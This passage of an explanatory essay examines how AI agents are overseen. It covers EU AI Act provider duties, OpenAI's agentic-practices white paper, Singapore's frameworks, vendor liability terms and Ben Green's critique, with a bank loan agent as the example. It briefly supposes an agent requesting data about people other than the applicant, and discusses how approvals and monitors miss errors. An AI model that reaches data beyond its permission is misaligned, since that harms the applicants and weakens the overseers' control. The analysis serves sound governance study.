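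The bank would then have to design the oversight as well as staff it. It would know its lending rules, but not how the agent had failed for other customers. To address this, the 2026 amendments require the original provider to supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". The Omnibus also allows fines for breaching this duty.

However, the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This is reasonable, since a company that sells a tool for summarising meetings shouldn't have to prepare documentation for every bank that misuses it. But a bank that does so anyway would take on the provider's duties with no right under this article to the information it needs to fulfil them. The bank would do better to negotiate for that information before buying,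 or choose an agent designed for loans.

### Guidance written for agents

The AI Act's drafters wrote rules for AI systems in general. OpenAI addressed agents specifically in December 2023, in the white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. It divides responsibility among the model developer, the system deployer and the user, and proposes seven practices:

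1. Check whether the agent is suitable for the task.
2. Limit its actions and require approval for some of them.
3. Give it sensible default behaviour.
4. Make its activity legible to the user.
5. Monitor it automatically.
6. Make its actions attributable to someone.
7. Make sure that people can interrupt it.

The second practice is the closest to plan review. Shavit and colleagues suggest that users authorise especially consequential actions in advance. They also foresaw that a user who has to approve many decisions must do so quickly and may lack the context to understand any of them, a problem that the later experiments measured. The paper offered these practices as a starting point for discussion and left many questions open, including how to design approvals that people would think about before giving. It is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since built an automated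 checker for much of this work.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help end users act responsibly. It also advises them to define checkpoints where an agent needs a person's approval, such as before a high-stakes or irreversible action. It warns of automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight continues to work. In the ski instructor's case, a checkpoint before the refusal letter would give the officer a chance to notice the error, but a checkpoint at the plan would give a better one because the choice of period would still be visible.

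The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 that also cover agents. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for managing the risk. The controls would include testing before deployment, human oversight and monitoring while the system runs, and banks would match them to the importance of each use. Monitoring a running agent can catch problems that a reviewer couldn't see in the plan, such as a request for data about someone other than the applicant. It might not catch the three-month average, because the agent is allowed to read three months of income.

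### What companies tell users

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in July 2025, it supported the statement "you're always in control" with specific features. The agent would ask permission before consequential actions, and the user could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. These features correspond fairly closely to the powers to override and stop in Article 14. But they can't guarantee that the user is always in control, because an action may finish before the user notices it, and the agent has to recognise that an action is consequential before it can ask permission.

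Under OpenAI's 2025 terms of use, customers had to evaluate the output for accuracy and use human review where appropriate. For customers in the United States, the terms also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the fees paid for the service over the previous twelve months. If an agent bought the wrong $5,000 machine and the shop refused to take it back, a customer who had paid $20 a month for the past year could have recovered at most $240 from OpenAI under that clause, or about 5% of the loss. Anthropic's consumer terms from the same year made users responsible for actions the service took on their behalf, as well as for what they typed.

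A company has good reasons for such terms, since it can't know what each customer wants, and unlimited liability for every misunderstood request could make a cheap agent impossible to sell. But the terms make the user responsible without giving them any additional way to check the agent. Someone who reads only the announcement may believe the product protects them from mistakes they would have to pay for under the contract. Contract terms can't remove a provider's duties to regulators under the AI Act. Consumer law also limits how far a company can exclude liability, more strictly in the EU than in most of the United States.

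### The case against relying on oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to justify a flawed system without making it safer. An agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the same risk.

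Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then need a chance to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the AI Act. A bank can't take a system out of the high-risk class by having a loan officer sign off on its decisions, and the provider has to meet requirements on accuracy and risk management whoever signs. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires evidence that reviewers catch errors. A regulator could read such a requirement into the word "effectively", and the missing standards could specify what it involves.

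Under Green's approach, the bank would have to test its officers before it deployed the agent. If they stopped only 15 of 100 faulty recommendations mixed in with many sound ones, the bank could no longer count their approval as a strong safeguard. It would have to show that the agent was safe enough with 85% of its faulty recommendations getting through, improve the review, or drop the project. Lending suits such a test because the bank can plant errors in old applications without harming anyone.

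Green's proposal would be slow and expensive if it covered every agent. He wrote about governments, where voters have a claim to decide. For a private bank, a financial regulator would probably have to take the public's place. Agents also change more often than most government software did in 2022, so a test from March may not apply to the version running in June.

There is still a good case for keeping a named person responsible. The ski instructor needs someone who can explain the refusal and has the power to reverse it. When everyone in an organisation shares responsibility, people can easily fail to act on it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian agency about the incident 29 days after documenting it, and a specific person with a duty to notify might have shortened that delay. Shavit and colleagues similarly argue that some person or organisation should be accountable for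 every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

The strength of this case depends on whom the organisation names. A bank officer expected to approve sixty recommendations in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including phone calls and breaks. The officer didn't choose the agent, its permissions or that workload, but the head of lending may have chosen all three and can change them. It makes sense for the officer to answer for a decision they had the time and information to make, and for the head of lending to answer for whether officers had that time and information.
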